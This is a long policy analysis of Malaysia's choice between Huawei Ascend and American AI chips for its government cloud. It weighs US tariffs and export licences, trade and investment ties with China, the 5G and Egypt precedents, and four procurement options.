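If chips made up 28% of Malaysia's exports to the US in 2025, as they did in 2024, its other exports there came to about 167 billion ringgit. If chips remain exempt, each percentage point of tariff on those other exports would cost about 1.7 billion ringgit a year. A 25% tariff would therefore cost 11.7 billion ringgit a year more than an 18% tariff, almost six times the cloud's entire budget. American importers would pay the tariff at the border and pass only part of it back to Malaysian suppliers. Further exemptions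 would reduce the total, while export growth since 2025 would increase it.

USTR might not impose the higher rate over one purchase. Its investigation concerns factory capacity, and officials setting tariffs for 14 economies may not change one country's rate because of a government computer system. A higher rate would also raise costs for American importers. But Malaysia would be taking that risk to save at most a fraction of 2 billion ringgit.

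Malaysia could also gain from cooperating, because under Article 5.2(4) the United States "may" take its cooperation into account when administering export controls. Such consideration mattered little when the two countries signed, but the licence rule of November 2026 has made it valuable. BIS can favour a cooperative country whether or not the agreement is in force.

Malaysia has a good reason to wait for the final tariff rate before ordering from Huawei. If it ordered earlier, US officials would still be judging its commitments. An order in the second quarter of 2027 could still provoke a response, but USTR would have to reopen a tariff decision it had just made.

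## What does Malaysia gain from China, and what could it lose?

China supplies more than a quarter of Malaysia's imports, including many of the parts that Malaysian factories turn into exports. It is also one of the three largest sources of newly approved foreign investment. Very little of this trade and investment depends on who supplies the government's AI cloud. China is not publicly known to have punished Malaysia for choosing another country's technology. If Malaysia declined the Ascend chips, it would most likely lose a discount and some goodwill, but a public ban on Huawei would be riskier.

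### A quarter of Malaysia's imports

China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner for 17 years in a row, according to DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. The breakdown for 2025 comes from The Star's *Malaysia's total trade in 2025 tops RM3 trillion, E&E drives export growth* (2026). The latest figures come from a Malaysian trade official's speech in Shandong, reported in Astro Awani's *Hubungan perdagangan Malaysia-China kekal teguh, MATRADE teroka peluang baharu di Linyi*. The official gave only total trade and exports for 2026, so imports and the balance are calculated by subtraction.

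| Billion ringgit | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China | 189 | 149 |
| Imports from China | 353 | 308 |
| Total | 542 | 457 |
| Balance | −164 | −160 |

Malaysia's trade with China is growing very fast. In the first eight months of 2026, its exports to China rose 23.7% and its imports from China rose about 41%. China is still only Malaysia's third-largest export market. Based on the national totals in Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 31.2 pct year on year in first eight months* (2026), China bought 11% of Malaysia's exports and supplied 27% of its imports.

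The deficit with China is less alarming than it looks by itself, because Malaysia had a surplus of 199 billion ringgit with the world as a whole in the same months. It buys parts and machines from China and sells finished goods elsewhere, especially to Singapore and the United States.

China's trade figures are much higher than Malaysia's. China's ambassador put trade in 2025 at $191.66 billion, according to The Star's *China-Malaysia trade hit US$191.66bil in 2025, says ambassador* (2026), while Malaysia's figure is roughly $127 billion. Part of the gap arises because Chinese customs counts imports by country of origin, so a chip packaged in Penang and shipped through Hong Kong counts as Malaysian. Oil probably explains much of the rest. In 2024 Chinese customs recorded about 1.4 million barrels a day of crude from Malaysia, more than twice what Malaysia produces, and oil traders believe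 most of it was Iranian oil transferred between ships at sea. The Malaysian figures are the better guide to what Malaysian companies buy and sell directly.

### Parts on their way to somewhere else

A Malaysian factory might build a server with Chinese circuit boards and power supplies and sell it to a data centre in Texas. The parts count as imports from China and the server counts as an export to the United States, although much of its value comes from China.

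No official figure shows how much of the trade works this way. DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025) puts intermediate goods at 51.5% of imports from all countries in November 2025. If imports from China had the same mix, about 159 billion of the 308 billion ringgit would be parts and materials. The share could be higher, because electronics, machinery and chemicals are the top imports from China. But some of those materials stay in Malaysia, for example in buildings and cars. A reasonable guess is that a third to a half of the imports from China go on to other markets inside Malaysian products.

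Other goods pass through Malaysia with little or no change. These re-exports made up 22% of Malaysia's exports in the same month, according to The Star's *Malaysia's exports rise 7% to RM135bil in Nov* (2025), though that figure covers goods from all countries.

If China stopped supplying parts, Malaysian factories would soon struggle to fill American orders. This is the most damaging thing China could do to Malaysia's economy, but Chinese manufacturers would also lose a large customer and an indirect route into the American market. The US government already dislikes that route, as its complaint about factory capacity in Malaysia shows.

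### Who invests more, the United States or China?

The United States led with 60 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Bernama's *Malaysia catat RM350.4 bilion pelaburan diluluskan pada sembilan bulan pertama 2026* (2026). China and Singapore had between 38 and 39 billion each. The order was completely different a year earlier (MIDA, 2025). The last column of the table shows the nine-month figures minus the half-year figures from BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026).

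| Approved investment, billion ringgit | January to September 2025 | January to September 2026 | July to September 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.3 | 60.0 | 26.9 |
| China | 35.8 | 38.6 | 22.1 |
| Singapore | 52.7 | 38.5 | 12.6 |
| Japan | 4.8 | 24.4 | 2.1 |

Malaysia approved more Chinese investment between July and September than in the previous six months. The American total is more than five times what it was a year earlier. Swings this large usually come from a few big projects, so either country's lead in a single year is weak evidence of which matters more to Malaysia.

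Singapore's share makes the comparison harder still, because companies from many countries invest in Malaysia through regional headquarters there. The American-owned landlord Bridge Data Centres, for example, has its head office in Singapore. DayOne, another Singapore company with data centres in Johor, began as the international arm of China's GDS. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia secures over 13 billion USD in Q3 digital investment* attributes 25.1 billion ringgit of approved digital investment in the third quarter of 2025 to "Singapore-based investors", compared with 6.4 billion from the United States and 3 billion from China.

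The published figures can't settle whether China or the United States is the larger investor, because some of the money recorded as Singaporean comes from those two countries. If all of Singapore's 38.5 billion ringgit in 2026 were Chinese, China's total would be 77 billion, ahead of the United States. If it were all American, the United States would have 98 billion, more than twice China's total. The actual split is somewhere between these extremes, and some of the money is Singapore's own.

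Actual investment looks different from approved investment. DOSM's *Foreign Direct Investment in Malaysia* lists Singapore, Hong Kong and China as the main sources of foreign direct investment in 2025. Hong Kong's figure has the same problem as Singapore's, since many mainland companies invest through the territory. American investors were not among the top three sources, but they were among the top three earners from existing investments. This fits the history, since American companies such as Intel have had profitable factories in Malaysia for decades, while much of the Chinese money is newer.

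Approved factories usually get built. Bernama reported that 87.4% of the 6,202 manufacturing projects Malaysia approved between 2021 and September 2026 were in production, under construction or installing machines. Few of the recently approved data centres are running yet, so a billion ringgit approved for a battery plant is more likely to produce a working site than a billion approved for a data centre, whichever country the money comes from.

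### Huawei's business and other technology ties

Huawei has worked in Malaysia since 2001. It sells equipment to the mobile operators, including for one of the two 5G networks. It also supplies equipment for TM's cloud and rents out computing through its own cloud business. In 2025 it promised to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI over three years. The training also serves Huawei, which needs engineers who know its systems in order to sell those systems, but the skills are useful to Malaysia whether or not the government buys Ascend chips.

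Chinese AI models have spread without government contracts because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies let anyone download theirs. The Malaysian company Zetrix used DeepSeek's technology for NurAI, a chatbot launched in 2025 and designed to follow Islamic principles. The downloaded models also run on Nvidia's chips, so Malaysia could refuse Huawei's hardware and still use them. China could not take back models that Malaysians had already downloaded. It could only stop releasing new ones, which would affect users worldwide.

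In November 2026, TM signed separate agreements with two more Chinese companies to develop and sell robotics in Malaysia, according to Tanner's *Telekom Malaysia expands digital ambitions into robotics*. One of them, AgiBot, made TM its exclusive provider in the country of a "sovereign advanced robotics platform", which will run on TM's existing cloud service, Cloud Alpha Edge. The announcement came less than two weeks after the new American chip rule took effect, so TM was evidently still willing to work with Chinese technology companies. But if AgiBot and other Chinese customers rented enough AI computing from TM, the rule's remote access requirement could apply.

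The political side of the technology relationship dates mostly from President Xi Jinping's visit to Kuala Lumpur in April 2025, when the two governments exchanged 31 documents on subjects that included AI and the digital economy. Under one of them, Malaysians and Chinese have been able to visit each other's countries for 30 days without a visa since July 2025. The AI cooperation was much vaguer. It committed the governments to work together, but did not commit Malaysia to buy Chinese chips or China to supply them.

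The table sorts the main ties by how firm they are.

| Tie | What exists |
|---|---|
| East Coast Rail Link, a railway across the peninsula | A construction contract with a Chinese state company and a Chinese loan |
| Huawei equipment in TM's cloud and the mobile networks | Equipment bought and in use |
| TM and AgiBot | A signed commercial agreement |
| Huawei and Malaysia's cyber security agency | A memorandum |
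| AI cooperation from April 2025 | A statement of intent between governments |
| Huawei's training promise | A company pledge |
| Proposals from Anwar's visit to Shenzhen | "Indicative" investment |

The last row refers to Anwar's trip to China for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026. The trip produced 9.2 billion ringgit of possible investment, according to The Star's *Malaysia draws RM9.2bil in indicative investment proposals from China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the Chinese investment Malaysia had approved in the previous nine months, but the companies could still change their minds.

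Anwar met four Chinese companies and two Malaysian ones in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. Malaysiakini's *PM holds talks with Chinese companies, seeks to deepen business ties* (2026) lists Chinese makers of medical equipment, battery materials and speciality chemicals, but not Huawei. A meeting with Huawei the day after the American chip rule took effect would have attracted attention in Washington, so Huawei's absence is weak evidence about the state of the chip talks. The list does show that most of what Malaysia currently wants from Chinese investors is unrelated to AI chips.

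Xi met Anwar on 20 November. In Xinhua's *Xi says China ready for closer cooperation with Malaysia* (2026), Xi talks about infrastructure, farm products, tourism and education, while Anwar brings up AI as an area for more cooperation. Neither leader mentions chips or Huawei. Official accounts of such meetings leave out anything awkward, but if the Ascend order were a major Chinese request, the meeting would have been an obvious occasion to at least hint at it.

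### China's complaint about the American trade deal

China has objected to Malaysia's dealings with the United States before. In November 2025, a month after Malaysia signed the reciprocal trade agreement, Chinese and Malaysian trade officials met to discuss it. China's Commerce Ministry then said it had grave concerns about parts of the text and asked Malaysia to consider its long-term interests.

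China had good reason to be concerned, because Malaysia had promised to align with American trade restrictions that often target Chinese companies. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, trade minister at the time, had already defended the clause on import restrictions by saying that it applied only to concerns Malaysia shared, and that Malaysia would decide what those were. That defence is less convincing for the export control clause, which does not use the word "shared".

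There is no sign that China penalised Malaysia after the complaint. Malaysia's exports to China grew by almost a quarter in the following year, approved Chinese investment rose slightly, and Xi received Anwar warmly. In March 2026 the government was still telling parliament that Malaysia was "friends to everyone", Bernama reported.

China's restraint may not last if the agreement takes effect. China has had little to punish so far because the agreement has not been ratified, but a Malaysian regulation restricting purchases from Huawei would give it more reason to retaliate.

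### What could China withhold?

China has punished several countries economically over political disputes, usually without announcing a formal sanction. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system, Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours there, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half in 2017. China put up barriers to Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In such cases China typically cites safety, quality or unfair pricing, which makes its measures hard to challenge under trade agreements.

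Sweden is the closest precedent for a technology choice. In October 2020 its telecoms regulator banned Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, from new 5G networks. The next year Ericsson, a Swedish competitor of Huawei that had argued against the ban, won about 2% of a big China Mobile 5G contract, down from about 11% in an earlier round.

Sweden had excluded Huawei by name on security grounds, and its largest telecoms equipment maker, Ericsson, depended on Chinese state companies for sales. Malaysia would only be choosing one bidder over another, and it has no company equivalent to Ericsson. It made a similar choice in 2021, when the state company that built its first 5G network chose Ericsson over Huawei. Malaysia's trade with China rose that year and the next.

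Malaysia also avoided retaliation for a bigger provocation in 2018, when Mahathir's government suspended the East Coast Rail Link, a flagship Chinese project. China negotiated instead, and in 2019 the price of the railway fell from 65.5 billion ringgit to 44 billion.

If China did want to put pressure on Malaysia, it would have several options.

**Investment.** The Chinese government could discourage state companies and banks from new projects in Malaysia, and private companies might follow. Projects under way would be much harder to stop without hurting their Chinese owners. The 9.2 billion ringgit of proposals from November would be easiest to withdraw, because nobody has committed the money yet.

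**Access to the Chinese market.** When China uses trade to apply political pressure, it usually targets farm goods, since inspectors can hold up perishable food without giving a political reason. China opened its market to fresh Malaysian durians only in 2024, and Xi said in November that he wanted farm trade to grow. Port delays would hurt durian growers badly but do little damage to the national economy. Electronics matter far more to Malaysia, but restricting them would also hurt the Chinese factories that need them.

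**Tourism.** China could end the visa waiver or advise its citizens against travel to Malaysia. Either step would do China little harm and would be visible in Malaysia, where the government counts on Chinese visitors, but China would find it difficult to justify such advice over a computer contract.

**Rare-earth technology** may be China's most useful source of leverage, because Malaysia has few alternatives. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. Malaysia has deposits and bans exports of the raw ore because it wants the processing done at home. China dominates the processing and has restricted exports of the technology since 2023. In October 2025 Reuters reported that China and Khazanah, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, were in early talks about a refinery in Malaysia. China could slow such a project without taking away anything Malaysia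 already has.

The Australian company Lynas runs a large rare-earth plant on Malaysia's east coast using non-Chinese technology, so Malaysia does not depend entirely on China in this area. China might also withhold its technology whatever chips Malaysia buys, because the unratified trade agreement commits Malaysia not to ban or limit rare-earth exports to the United States.

### Limits on how close Malaysia wants to be

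Malaysia and China have a serious dispute at sea. China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters off the Malaysian states of Sarawak and Sabah where the national oil company, Petronas, produces gas. Chinese coast guard ships patrol there regularly. In 2021 Malaysia sent up fighter jets after 16 Chinese military transport aircraft flew toward Sarawak. Anwar said in 2024 that Malaysia would keep exploring for oil and gas in the area despite Chinese protests, and it has done so.

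Malaysia generally handles the dispute quietly, through private protests and regional talks. In November 2026 it called for a new political commitment to speed up negotiations on a code of conduct for the sea, according to a headline on Astro Awani's *ASEAN 2026* page. China and the South-East Asian countries have been negotiating the code for more than twenty years.

The dispute suggests that China will tolerate a good deal from Malaysia, because drilling in waters that China claims is a much bigger affront than buying Nvidia's chips. But it also gives Malaysia a reason to be careful about what data it stores on Chinese equipment. The Sovereign AI Cloud is reportedly meant to hold military and intelligence data, and the ships and aircraft that Malaysia's forces watch off Sarawak are often Chinese.

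China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. It deserves at least as much suspicion as the American Cloud Act, which Anwar complains about, because it is broad and does not depend on a court order. Neither law would apply to Malaysia's files just because of who made the chips. The danger comes from maintenance, since Huawei's engineers might need access to the machines to repair them, and its software updates would run on them for years. Huawei has always denied that it spies for China.

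TM could reduce the risk by keeping the system off the internet, checking updates before installing them and having its own staff do the repairs. These measures cost money and require skills that TM would first have to acquire. A simpler solution is to keep the most sensitive data off Huawei's machines, but Anwar gave that data as the reason for building the cloud, and Malaysia would then need a second system to hold it.

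### Would declining Huawei's chips carry a price?

Malaysia would probably lose something by turning down Huawei's chips, but mostly benefits it would otherwise have received. China has little reason to punish Malaysia for this, because it can easily sell the chips at home. China would lose the prestige of a first foreign government customer, but retaliating over that would damage relations with a country where Chinese companies own chip-packaging plants and rent American AI computing that they can't buy at home.

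Malaysia would give up some benefits by ruling out Huawei, but they are limited. If 1.2 billion ringgit of the budget goes on AI systems, as assumed earlier, even free Huawei chips could save no more than that, which is about two days of Malaysia's exports to China. Huawei might also offer more training or some local assembly as part of a deal. Malaysia would lose bargaining power too, because Nvidia and the American government would have less reason to offer good terms if they weren't competing with Huawei. That alone is a good reason to keep Huawei in the competition until Malaysia has a firm American offer, with a licence.

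A Chinese penalty is unlikely, but it could be expensive. Losing 1% of a year's exports to China would cost Malaysian companies about 2.2 billion ringgit in sales, more than the cloud's whole budget. The risk depends partly on how Malaysia turns Huawei down. If it holds a second tender and picks Nvidia on speed, software and running costs, China will have little to object to. If it announces that Huawei is untrustworthy, or tells Malaysian companies not to buy Ascend chips, its position would be closer to Sweden's. China has already warned that helping to enforce the American guidance on those chips may break Chinese law.

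## Can Malaysia use both countries' AI technology?

Malaysia already uses both. Telekom Malaysia (TM) rents out computing on Nvidia chips and has Huawei equipment in its cloud network, and Malaysian companies build products on Chinese AI models. Buying AI chips from both countries would be harder, because US officials presume that any order of Huawei's Ascend chips breaks their rules, and they can withhold the American chips Malaysia would also want. The safest way to combine the two countries' technology is to run Chinese models on American chips.

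### What hedging means

Scholars of international relations call Malaysia's approach hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a professor at the National University of Malaysia, is one of the main writers on the subject. *Actively Choosing Not to Choose* (Kuik, 2026) sorts relationships by how much states commit to each other. Partners cooperate where their interests meet. Aligned states also consult regularly and coordinate some of what they do, and allies make a binding promise to defend each other. A hedging state aligns with several powers at once, including rivals, and avoids an alliance against any of them.

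The line between hedging and neutrality is less clear, because scholars define neutrality differently. 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence* treats it as a separate policy from hedging, as it does bandwagoning (siding with a threatening power) and balancing (joining others against it). Kuik regards Malaysia's neutrality as a kind of hedging, and contrasts it with passive neutrality, in which a government only declares that it takes no side. A passively neutral Malaysia might avoid any chip deal that could offend someone, whereas hedging means making deals with both powers, so that each has a reason to treat Malaysia well and Malaysia can turn to one if the other lets it down.

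Hedging governments often do contradictory things on purpose. Kuik describes how Vietnam resists China's claims in the South China Sea while its Communist Party keeps up close ties with China's. Small states mix the two because always saying yes would make them subservient and anger their own public, while always saying no would risk punishment. Anwar's speech of 1 December 2026 fits this pattern. He accepted American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia but refused to apply them to anyone else.

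In Kuik's account, a small state should take sides only when it faces an unmistakable threat and has an ally it can rely on. Malaysia has neither. Chinese ships patrol waters off Sarawak that Malaysia claims, but they don't threaten the country's survival, and the United States has no treaty duty to defend Malaysia. In *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, an earlier article on Malaysia's China policy, Kuik and Jamil (2024) argue more generally that hedging ends when the conditions that produced it fade.

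The chip dispute suggests that hedging can also fail when one power controls something that a small state can't replace, because the state could then lose too much by continuing to hedge. In *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0* (2026), Kuik accepts that US-Chinese rivalry is making neutrality harder to maintain, and that Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States contains "poison pill provisions" that could prevent close ties with China. He still thinks hedging is possible, partly because the two powers are at peace and partly because Malaysia can make up in one sector for what it concedes in another. He published this in January 2026, ten months before the US government began requiring licences for most Malaysian purchases of advanced AI chips.

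Kuik is close to the policy he describes. He led the team that wrote Malaysia's first defence white paper and sat on a foreign ministry advisory council in 2023 and 2024. A bigger problem is that his framework would count either purchase as hedging. Malaysia could buy from Huawei to offset its dependence on American chips, or from Nvidia to offset its Chinese 5G equipment. In The Sun Malaysia's *Neutrality stand under pressure* (2026), the law scholar Mohd Yazid Zul Kepli expects Malaysian foreign policy to become more cautious and avoid relying too much on any one power. For AI chips those two aims conflict, because the cautious choice is to keep relying on the United States.

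Amalina Anuar, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, argues in Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* that balanced national totals for trade and investment can hide heavy dependence within an industry. Malaysia's chip industry hosts both American and Chinese companies, but it depends on American design software and on machines from the United States and its allies. Its rare earth industry could depend on China instead, because Malaysia's deposits require an extraction technique that China developed and dominates.

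By that test, AI computing is one of the least neutral parts of Malaysia's economy, since nearly all the accelerators appear to be American. A government cloud full of Ascend chips would hardly change this, because it would use only about 1% of the country's data centre capacity. Ministries would gain a second source of computing, but the rest of the industry would depend on American chips as much as before.

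### The 5G precedent

Malaysia has already overridden American objections to Huawei once, in its 5G phone networks. In 2021 the state company Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) chose Sweden's Ericsson to build a single 5G network that all the phone companies would share. Anwar's government, which took office in November 2022, reviewed the arrangement. The United States and the European Union warned that letting Huawei in could endanger Malaysia's national security (Law, 2023, *US, EU Warns Malaysia Of National Security Risks In Huawei 5G Bid*).

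Later in May 2023 Malaysia announced a second network. The official reason was to break up a monopoly. But according to The Star's *U Mobile to partner with China's Huawei and ZTE for 5G network* (2025), Anwar said in September 2023 that the change would also let Huawei take part more effectively and give Malaysia a balance of Western and Eastern technology.

The government approved U Mobile, a Malaysian phone company, to build the second network in November 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *U Mobile awards deals to Chinese vendors for new 5G network*. On 15 April 2025, the day Xi Jinping arrived in Kuala Lumpur for a state visit, U Mobile named Huawei and ZTE as its suppliers. Huawei would equip Peninsular Malaysia and ZTE the states of Sabah and Sarawak, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE for 5G network* (2025). U Mobile (2025)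 planned to cover 80% of populated areas within a year and 90% within two.

This may partly reflect who bid, not just deliberate balancing. U Mobile had approached suppliers around the world, but only Huawei and ZTE responded to its tender, its technology chief told SoyaCincau (2025). Western companies may have disliked the terms or assumed that they would lose. The same could happen with AI chips if Malaysia holds a second tender and no American supplier can promise a licence. Huawei could then win because nobody else made a firm offer.

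Malaysia's relations with the United States improved despite the second network. Six months after U Mobile named its suppliers, Trump came to Kuala Lumpur and signed the trade agreement. Under it, Malaysia faced the same 19% tariff as Indonesia and Thailand. Malaysian officials could reasonably have concluded that the consequences of ignoring American warnings about Huawei were milder than they had feared.

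Applying that conclusion to AI chips would be risky. Huawei's main Western competitors in 5G, Ericsson and Nokia, are European, so the US government could not easily punish Malaysia by withholding the alternative. It can with AI chips, because Nvidia and AMD are American and Malaysian buyers now need US licences for their best products. US officials have also published a presumption that the Ascend 910C is illegal. They had published none for Huawei's base stations, and the Entity List did not stop U Mobile from buying them.

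The buyers also differ. A private company bought the Chinese 5G equipment while DNB kept its Ericsson network, so neither had to explain the other's equipment. In the AI project, TM would run the Huawei system itself and would have to answer to American suppliers for it.

### What happened when Huawei bid in Egypt

Egypt faced a similar choice shortly before Malaysia's became public. In response to an Egyptian government tender, Huawei had offered to build AI data centres in twelve months. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from its Ascend 950 line for training models, plus 600 Ascend chips for two clusters that would run trained models. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the sites were meant for military, surveillance and other government uses, so security was as much an issue there as in Malaysia.

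Huawei's bid in Egypt was small. By the specifications given earlier, its 2,008 950DTs would do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 390 Blackwell chips. Malaysia might buy six times as many Ascends. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US State Department nevertheless began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) attributes this reaction to the precedent a sale would set. Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend systems in the Gulf and South-East Asia without success, and a first sale would prove that foreign demand existed.

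Xi visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sisi to expand cooperation on AI. A week later, three companies signed agreements for what they called Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, which will use Nvidia's technology (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats the deal as an American victory.

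The deal was a victory for Nvidia, but none of the three companies is American. Vodafone is British, Elsewedy is Egyptian, and Cassava, which will run the site and rent out its chips, is a pan-African company. They had probably been negotiating for months, so Huawei's bid may have sped up the talks or made no difference. The deal doesn't settle the government tender, and Egypt could still buy from Huawei as well.

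Cyprus News Agency's *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026) gives the announced size as 200 megawatts and the price as $1 billion, but at the costs assumed earlier for Johor, 200 megawatts of Blackwell chips and the buildings for them would cost about $7 billion. The $1 billion is closer to the price of the first stage, which Williams puts at 20 megawatts. In November an American company, Aedan Looking Glass, and a Saudi-backed developer announced another AI data centre near Cairo, worth $750 million, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

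Egypt's experience supports the idea that a Huawei bid gets American attention quickly. But Egypt risked much less than Malaysia would by worrying American officials, because it had no large data centre industry waiting for US chip licences.

The Gulf states have used both countries' technology for years, but for different purposes. Lee cites dozens of agreements by Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, for uses such as smart cities, surveillance and Arabic-language AI. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime. Saudi Arabia and the UAE turned to the United States for powerful accelerators. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of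 Nvidia's GB300 chips, about six times what Malaysia's cloud budget would cover.

G42 is the closest comparison for TM because it is state-backed and did business with both sides. In 2023 it began removing Huawei equipment to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the next year. US officials have not publicly told TM to choose, but an order for Ascend accelerators could prompt them to.

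### What the United States can offer

The State Department's effort in Egypt responded to one bid. The US also has a standing programme to export complete AI systems, which Trump ordered in July 2025, and Malaysia is already among its markets. The programme can include federal finance. A full package includes accelerators, storage and networking, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or education.

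A package like that would leave TM with less engineering work and give American officials a stake in getting the licence approved. But it could defeat the purpose of the project. If an American cloud company held the data, the Cloud Act would apply, and ministries would depend on American software as well as American chips. Malaysia would do better to ask for the hardware, the finance and the licence, and leave TM to run the cloud and choose the models.

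The most concrete American option in the September reporting was a second tender in which Nvidia and AMD could bid. A discount on American chips would be worth little to Malaysia without a licence to export them, so Malaysia could reasonably insist that a bidder obtain the licence before they sign a contract.

### Is the purchase worth the risk?

The government plans to spend 2 billion ringgit on the cloud. That equals about 1.6% of the 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

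The two sums are different kinds of money. The 2 billion ringgit is public money, which the government controls and taxpayers lose if the project fails. The 123.5 billion is what companies, mostly private, have permission to spend over several years. They will never spend some of it, and much of the rest will go abroad to pay for chips. A better measure of what Malaysia gets from the industry is MIDA's projection that data centres would add 14.1 billion ringgit to the economy in 2025. If the government spread the cloud's cost over five years, it would spend 400 million a year, or 2.8% of that contribution. The project is still small by this measure, but less so than when compared with the approved investment.

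Anwar's government reportedly sees the purchase as purely commercial. According to Сизов, the government also has a wider industrial aim and encourages local telecommunications companies to offer broader AI systems with foreign partners. Anwar made a similar argument for balance in 5G. Kuik explains the theory behind it, which is that a small country can get better terms from two powers when they compete for its support.

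Malaysia has this bargaining power only until it signs an order with Huawei. After that, American companies would have little reason to improve their offers for this project, and US officials would have a reason to delay the next licence. The threat to buy from Huawei also has to be believable. American negotiators may suspect a bluff, because Malaysia withdrew an Ascend announcement within a day in 2025 and Huawei has reportedly paused its foreign launch.

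Amalina makes a strong case for caution, though she writes about the chip industry and not about this purchase. Semiconductors support 72,000 skilled workers and 7,200 local suppliers in Malaysia, and she argues that most governments would not endanger such an important sector to stay neutral elsewhere. She rejects the usual reply that the United States needs Malaysia's factories too and would hurt Intel and other American companies by punishing the country. In her view, "being needed means being subject to conditions, not exempt from them." The November licence rule supports her, because it applied to Malaysia despite what American companies own there.

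A rough calculation shows how much risk Malaysia could sensibly accept. Suppose Huawei's offer saved 400 million ringgit, a third of the assumed hardware budget, while American retaliation through slow licences cost Malaysia 1.4 billion ringgit, a tenth of one year's contribution from data centres. The purchase would then be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below about 28%. Nobody outside the US government can quantify that chance, but it would be hard to argue confidently that it is so low. Damage to the chip factories or higher tariffs would lower the acceptable risk further.

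David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that limits on American chips push other countries toward Huawei. Recent events in China lend his argument some support. According to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting money meant for Nvidia's technology to Chinese chips, amid greater US scrutiny and the limits on remote access.

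But Chinese companies are a poor guide to what Malaysia will do, because their government wants them to buy Chinese chips and they can get help from Huawei's engineers at home. Malaysia yielded to pressure in 2025, when it withdrew the Ascend announcement. Sacks's argument becomes stronger if the US government warns Malaysia against Huawei but fails to approve the alternative, since a ministry that needs computers can't wait indefinitely.

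The shift in China also matters to Malaysia because data centres in Johor could lose tenants if ByteDance and the others spend less on Nvidia computing, whatever chips the government buys. Losing them would slightly weaken the case for caution, because Malaysia would have less business to protect. But it would also make the remaining customers, many of them American cloud companies, more important.

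### Four ways to proceed

Malaysia could buy only from Huawei, buy only from an American supplier, build separate systems with technology from each, or wait. The table assumes TM runs the cloud unless the text says otherwise.

| | Huawei only | US supplier only | Separate systems | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data control | US can't easily cut off the chips, but Huawei may need access for repairs | Local control, but expansion needs US licences | Secret data can stay off Huawei's machines | No improvement yet |
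| Cost | Highest for the same work, unless the discount is very large | Lowest for the same work at the middle prices assumed earlier | In between for hardware, plus a second set of skills | Little now, but ministries wait |
| Legal risk | High under US law, low under Chinese law | Low with a licence and no Huawei contract to cancel | High under US law for whoever runs the Ascend chips | No new risk |
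| US reaction | Slower licences or higher tariffs possible | Favourable | Probably close to Huawei only | Mild |
| Chinese reaction | Favourable | Some disappointment | Favourable | Mild |

Running separate Nvidia and Huawei systems would be a compromise that matches what Malaysia did in 5G. Halving the Huawei order would not halve the legal risk, though, because General Prohibition 10, the US rule behind the warning on Ascend chips, has no minimum quantity. If Malaysia split 1.2 billion ringgit evenly at the middle prices, it would get about 12,000 petaflops, compared with 14,800 from Nvidia alone and 9,300 from Huawei alone. It would also need engineers who knew each system, and it couldn't easily move work between the two systems.

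The compromise would be safer if the separate machines also had separate operators. TM could run an American system for confidential data, while a company with no American business to lose ran a small Ascend system for public information. This would better protect TM's supplies, as long as TM had no part in the Ascend system. The other company would still face the US prohibition, and American officials might still blame the Malaysian government for funding the system.

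Malaysia could use Chinese technology at much lower risk by running models from DeepSeek or Alibaba on American chips. The November rule concerns data centres that provide computing to Chinese companies, so a Malaysian ministry's use of a downloaded Chinese model on TM's machines would not count toward the rule's remote access limit. TM would have to test the models for security flaws and political bias, as it should with any model. This option would disappoint Huawei, but it would let Malaysia use software from both countries without a second set of hardware.

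Buying only American chips leaves Malaysia exposed to future US licence decisions, and no contract with Nvidia can remove that risk. TM could reduce it by buying spare parts and some extra capacity under the first licence. The chips would keep working if the US government later refused to approve more, although TM might lose software updates and support.

The case for a short delay is stronger than usual because several uncertainties should shrink in early 2027. The US government is due to set Malaysia's tariff, Huawei plans to release a newer chip, and a licence application made now might have an answer. Malaysia also needs answers to the questions it asked US officials in November about licensing and data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). In the meantime, TM could test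 a 910C in a laboratory, since US officials have said they will not punish such testing.

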